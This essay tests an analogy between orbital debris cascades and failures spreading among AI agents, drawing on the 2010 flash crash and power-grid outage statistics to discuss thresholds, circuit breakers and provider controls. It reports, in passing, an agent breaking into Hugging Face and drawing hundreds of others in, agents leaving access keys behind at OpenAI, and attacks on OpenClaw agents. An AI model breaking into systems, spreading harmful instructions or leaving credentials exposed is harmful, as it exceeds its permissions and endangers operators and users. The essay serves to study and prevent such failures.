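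## The argument from orbit to AI agents, tested premise by premise

The argument from orbital debris to AI agents has six premises:

1. Each operator's safety choices affect others.
2. One failure can cause more.
3. Beyond some threshold, failures multiply.
4. The damage lasts.
5. Causes are hard to trace.
6. No authority can impose rules on everyone.

It concludes that governments and companies should set norms for AI agents before failures reach the threshold.

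### How well the premises hold

Satellites and agents can both harm people who have no say in how their operators run them. *Could space debris block access to outer space* calls debris a classic commons problem, in which people predictably invest too little. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, warns that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, even when one organisation controls them all.

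In both settings, one failure can also lead to others. Aerospace America recounts that a piece of an Ariane rocket hit the French satellite Cerise in 1996. In July 2026, one agent's break-in at Hugging Face led hundreds of other agents to get involved.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker. For orbit, it comes from models, and Forethought notes that more detailed work since 1978 suggests many orbits can hold more objects than the simplest models imply. Simulated agents have reached an R above 1, but nobody has measured R in a real deployment.

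How long damage lasts depends on where it happens. Debris at 800 km can stay in orbit for centuries, while SpaceX says a failed Starlink satellite falls within five or six years. Most software faults last hours or days.

Causes are hard to trace in both settings. Small pieces of debris carry no record of their origin. Agents produce long records, but these may be split among several companies.

The last premise fits orbit much better than it fits agents. Most agents depend on companies that can cut them off, and the European Union can fine some of those companies.

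### Early norms in a crowded orbit

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would also require that norms set in time keep a system below its threshold. Orbit offers little evidence that they do. Kessler and Anz-Meador put the region between 800 and 970 km above the runaway threshold in 1999, three years before the first joint guidelines, so the norms came late there. They came early for the region between about 520 and 800 km, but by March 2025 Lewis and Kessler found nearly all of it at or above the threshold too.

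Guidelines on disposal and explosions set no limit on the number of satellites, so they could not have stopped the crowding, even allowing for the avoidance manoeuvres that the calculation left out.

Norms for AI agents could easily repeat this mistake by setting a standard for each agent and none for the number of contacts between them. The orbital record does not weaken the case for acting early, but it does mean that a norm has to limit the quantities that determine R, such as the number of contacts and the time an affected agent goes uncorrected.

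### Patches, rollbacks and what they leave behind

Uncertainty about the threshold is also a reason to wait. A rule that companies adopt before anyone has measured R might restrict harmless activity and miss the dangerous kind. Whether waiting is wise depends largely on how much damage a first cascade would do.

Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year and would prevent a cascade that has a 10% chance of happening each year. The rule is worth its cost if the cascade would do more than $1 billion of damage. A cascade that does $20 million of damage an hour would have to last more than 50 hours to reach that amount, and engineers often fix software faults faster than that. The ability to patch software and restore earlier versions therefore weakens the conclusion more than any other difference between orbit and AI agents.

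A rollback can restore files but cannot recall a leaked password or a sent email, and to use one, engineers need to know when the damage began. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an experiment in which AI repeatedly rewrote an article. GPT-3.5 then answered questions about it, and its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less accuracy, but there would still be no single rewrite to undo. Darius and colleagues also count slow erosion as a systemic risk, citing the example of social media increasing political polarisation.

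Some software damage also persists because nobody looks for it, like the access keys that agents left behind at OpenAI in July 2026. Expiry dates would limit how long credentials and shared notes last, roughly as drag limits how long debris stays in low orbits. The orbital argument is still strong for this kind of damage, and disposal rules are the right part of it to copy.

### Cascades that take minutes

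Just above the runaway threshold, the number of fragments in one simulated orbital band took about 100 years to double. Regulators could write rules during a cascade that slow, but they would not have time to do so during a cascade among AI agents. If each affected agent affects two others within a minute, about 1,000 new agents are affected in the tenth minute.

Real agents have been slower than that so far. On the main message board of July 2026, 53 agents posted within three hours. If the number grew exponentially from one, it doubled about every half hour. This does not measure R, because some of those agents may have found the board independently. But at that pace, a problem would grow about 64-fold during a three-hour delay in responding, and OpenAI took almost eleven days to respond.

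A cascade among AI agents can unfold within minutes, which strengthens the case for preparing in advance because nobody can negotiate a response in that time. A general promise to act responsibly is also of little use at that speed, so operators need automatic limits and a person with the authority to stop agents without asking for permission.

Agents that repair systems need an off switch too. Hochstein imagines engineers fighting their own repair agents, which keep trying fixes that fail.

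### Adaptation and taught immunity

An attacker can rewrite a message that failed, whereas a debris fragment cannot change course to reach another satellite. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* points out that agents, unlike ordinary software, can also learn and rewrite themselves while they operate. The peace research institute SIPRI describes a defensive agent that learns to protect its network by active rather than passive defence. If the attacking agent responds in kind, the two could escalate without anyone planning it.

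An R of 0.8 this month may therefore not hold next month. This undermines the idea of a fixed threshold, but norms are still needed. Rules about particular methods would go out of date faster than the 25-year rule did. Regular retesting and limits on total activity should last longer, because they don't depend on predicting the next attack.

Adaptation also helps defenders, because people can teach agents to resist. If a share *v* of agents receives a protection that lowers their chance of adopting a failure by a fraction *e*, then

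new R = R × (1 − *ev*).

The highest early R in the simulated workplaces was 2.1. If just over half the agents had perfect protection, that R would fall below 1. The strictest written cautions tested on OpenClaw agents reduced the attack success rate by only 43%. Giving every agent protection that strong would reduce an R of 1.6 to 0.9, but an R of 2.1 only to 1.2. These figures combine separate experiments, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect to expect.

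A provider can add such a warning to every agent it hosts overnight, while nobody can add shields to thousands of satellites already in orbit. Taught immunity therefore weakens the conclusion for failures that researchers have already seen. It gives less protection against new failures and none against overload, because an agent that distrusts every message can still send too many requests.

### Providers as controls and common causes

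Gilbert + Tobin expects a small number of models to power many agents, which gives society a means of control that orbit lacks. By the arithmetic above, if R is 2.1, a provider that hosts 60% of agents could end a cascade by suspending its agents, because R among the rest would be about 0.8. Suspending 40% of agents would not be enough, because R would still be about 1.3.

But suspending 60% of the world's agents would itself be a common-cause failure. Providers can also cause one by accident. Woods (2025) gives the example of the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which one breakdown in one layer cut off many apparently unrelated users from critical services.

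Concentration among a few providers therefore weakens the premise that nobody can impose rules, which in turn weakens the case for relying on voluntary norms among thousands of operators. Legal duties on those providers would work faster and be easier to check. Providers could be required to test each update on a small share of agents first, and to be able to suspend one group of agents without stopping the rest. These duties would not cover agents that people run from downloaded models, so voluntary norms would still matter for those agents.

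### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets resemble infrastructure shared by AI agents in ways that orbit does not. Many traders are computer programs that react within seconds and adapt to the rules, and each exchange has an operator that can stop trading.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of the best-known example. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

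High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, took some of the contracts at first but did not want to keep them. They and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders then traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. This increased the volume without bringing in new buyers. Because the fund's program was set to sell 9% of volume, those 27,000 contracts alone called for it to sell about 2,400 more.

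By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. By 3:08 they were almost back to where they had started.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved the same way when prices fell as they had on the three previous days. A safety test of each program by itself could easily have missed the problem.

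The pause also worked before anyone knew the cause. The regulators published their final report on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, which regulates futures markets.

But the pause covered only one market. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that share prices kept falling steeply after futures had stopped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official account gives the same order of events.

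### Circuit breakers since 2010

The market-wide circuit breakers of the time never tripped because the fall was not broad enough. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* explains the changes that followed. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes after a sharp price move. A single mistaken trade could set off this pause, so in 2013 exchanges began replacing it with price bands. They now block trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pause trading only if the price doesn't return within 15 seconds. A cloud provider could copy this design by first refusing only abnormal requests, then stopping all new ones if that fails.

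Evidence on whether market-wide halts work comes mainly from March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered four of them. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), made up of exchanges, their industry regulator and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders had held back just before them.

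*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite danger. In its model, investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt rush to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. Its data on futures from 2013 to 2020 fit this "magnet effect", since prices became more volatile as the market approached the threshold for a halt. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) reports that China introduced a breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

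Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Both favourable studies come from exchanges or their trade body, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without halts. The evidence for a magnet effect has another possible explanation, since bad news alone could make prices fall and become more volatile at the same time. The halts did not remove the cause of the falls. On 16 March 2020 the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, and it ended the day down 12%.

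Uncoordinated pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, which are funds bought and sold like shares. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that a preliminary SEC study attributed part of the turmoil to trading rules and opening procedures.

These cases matter for AI agents because agents would learn where a cut-off lies. If a cloud provider refused requests for new servers once 95% of its capacity was in use, agents might rush to reserve servers at 90%. A queue that serves urgent requests first would give them less reason to rush than a cut-off would.

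### Reproduction numbers from power lines

Electricity grids have long, routine records of small failures, which research on AI agents lacks. When a power line switches off automatically, its current moves to other lines and may overload them, but the failure usually spreads no further.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, and as the start of a new stage in the same cascade if the gap was shorter than that but longer than a minute. The first stages contained 6,254 outages and the second stages 1,143, so each initial outage led to an average of 0.18 more, which is the equivalent of R for debris and agents.

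R then rose with each step, to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and levelled off at roughly 0.75. The average over all stages was 0.29. If R had stayed at that average, long cascades would have been almost impossible, and the initial outages would have led to about 0.03 outages ten steps later, compared with the 31 that the utility recorded.

An average R can therefore hide most of the danger. The increase in R has at least two possible explanations. Each outage may weaken the grid and make the next more likely, or long cascades may tend to happen on bad days. Suppose 95% of initial outages happen on calm days with an R of 0.15, and 5% on stormy days with an R of 0.75. The average R for successive steps would be 0.18, 0.28, 0.49, 0.67 and 0.73, close to the recorded values, even though R stays constant on each kind of day.

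Weather does play a part. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, found that bad weather increases outage rates and interacts with cascading. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, measured the difference in 14 years of records containing 6,687 cascades. The probability that a cascade has exactly *k* stages closely followed

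P(*k*) = 1 / (ζ(*s*) × *k*^*s*),

where ζ(*s*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lower *s* means more long cascades. Overall *s* was 3.0, so doubling the number of stages made a cascade eight times rarer, and 0.5% of cascades had ten stages or more. During storms *s* fell to 2.2, and the share rose to 3.7%. The pattern also held outside storms, which means that storms alone cannot explain why R increases.

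The two explanations call for different precautions. If failures weaken the system, isolating the first few helps most. Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing early spread prevents more long cascades than reducing late spread. If bad days are the main cause, operators should also recognise those days and keep more spare capacity. For AI agents, a bad day might be one when a major cloud provider is down or thousands of companies install the same urgent patch.

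Power grid failures often skip the nearest lines. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) mapped 2,426 steps between successive stages of cascading outages. In 23% of steps the same line failed again, in 17% a neighbouring line failed, and in 60% the failure spread further. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. A map of which agents exchange messages could similarly miss some of the paths by which failures spread, because agents that never communicate may still compete for the same servers.

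Counting only one kind of failure also makes a system look safer than it is. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found this in simulated blackouts by tracking line outages together with lost power supply and cut-off parts of the grid. The same could be true of agents. Suppose each misled agent, on average, misleads 0.6 others and overloads 0.5 services, while each overloaded service overloads 0.6 others and misleads 0.5 agents. Either kind of failure would die out on its own, but together they grow because each failure causes an average of 1.1 more.

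These estimates infer cascades from timing, which is a weakness because unrelated failures can occur close together. In the 14-year data, 16% of cascades went beyond the first stage. If unrelated cascades began at random at the utility's average rate, another would start within an hour about 5% of the time. Up to a third of the apparent spread after the first stage could therefore be coincidence. The much higher R at later stages is harder to explain as coincidence.

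### Matching the model to the failure

| Model | Agent failures it fits best | What it leaves out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Agents competing for prices, cloud capacity or another shared quantity | Harmful text that passes between agents | Coordinated pauses and limits on total activity |
| Power grid | Outages that combine a shared cause with overload | Attackers who adapt | Spare capacity, early isolation and incident records |
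| Orbital debris | Code, credentials and files that remain dangerous after their makers have gone | Speed, patches and central control | Expiry dates, clean-up and limits on the number of sources |

The power grid is the best general model for failures of shared infrastructure, because it allows for common causes and cascades at once, and the data exist to estimate both. The flash crash is a closer model for a runaway reaction among agents that all respond to the same signal. The epidemic model is better for a false belief or a harmful instruction that spreads through messages, which neither of the other two describes.

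Whether R rises or falls during a cascade could help an investigator choose between explanations. R fell over time in the simulated workplaces, but on the grid it rises from one stage to the next. In agents' incident records, a rising R would suggest growing overload or a bad day, while a falling R would suggest contagion in a limited population.

Companies could begin collecting such records now, but they could not copy the grid's one-hour rule. If a cloud provider had 100 unrelated incidents a day, nearly 99% would follow another within an hour, and the rule would merge almost all of them into a few very large cascades. It would also split a real cascade if a harmful file sat unread overnight before causing the next failure. Companies would instead have to record which file, message or service connected one failure to the next.

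The records would also need to be large. Dobson estimates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to determine the share of large ones to within a factor of 1.5. He says collecting that many would take 1.3 years, but he appears to have counted individual outages instead of cascades. At the utility's actual rate, it would take about two years. A single company may never see 1,000 cascades among its agents, so companies would probably have to pool their records.

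Even then, rare large events could dominate the harm. *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages* (Dobson, 2019) presents data on blackouts in western North America from 1984 to 2006, in which the chance of exceeding a given size fell only about tenfold for each tenfold increase in size. Dobson concludes that large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones. If agent failures follow a similar pattern, a few years without a large failure would be weak evidence that the system is safe.
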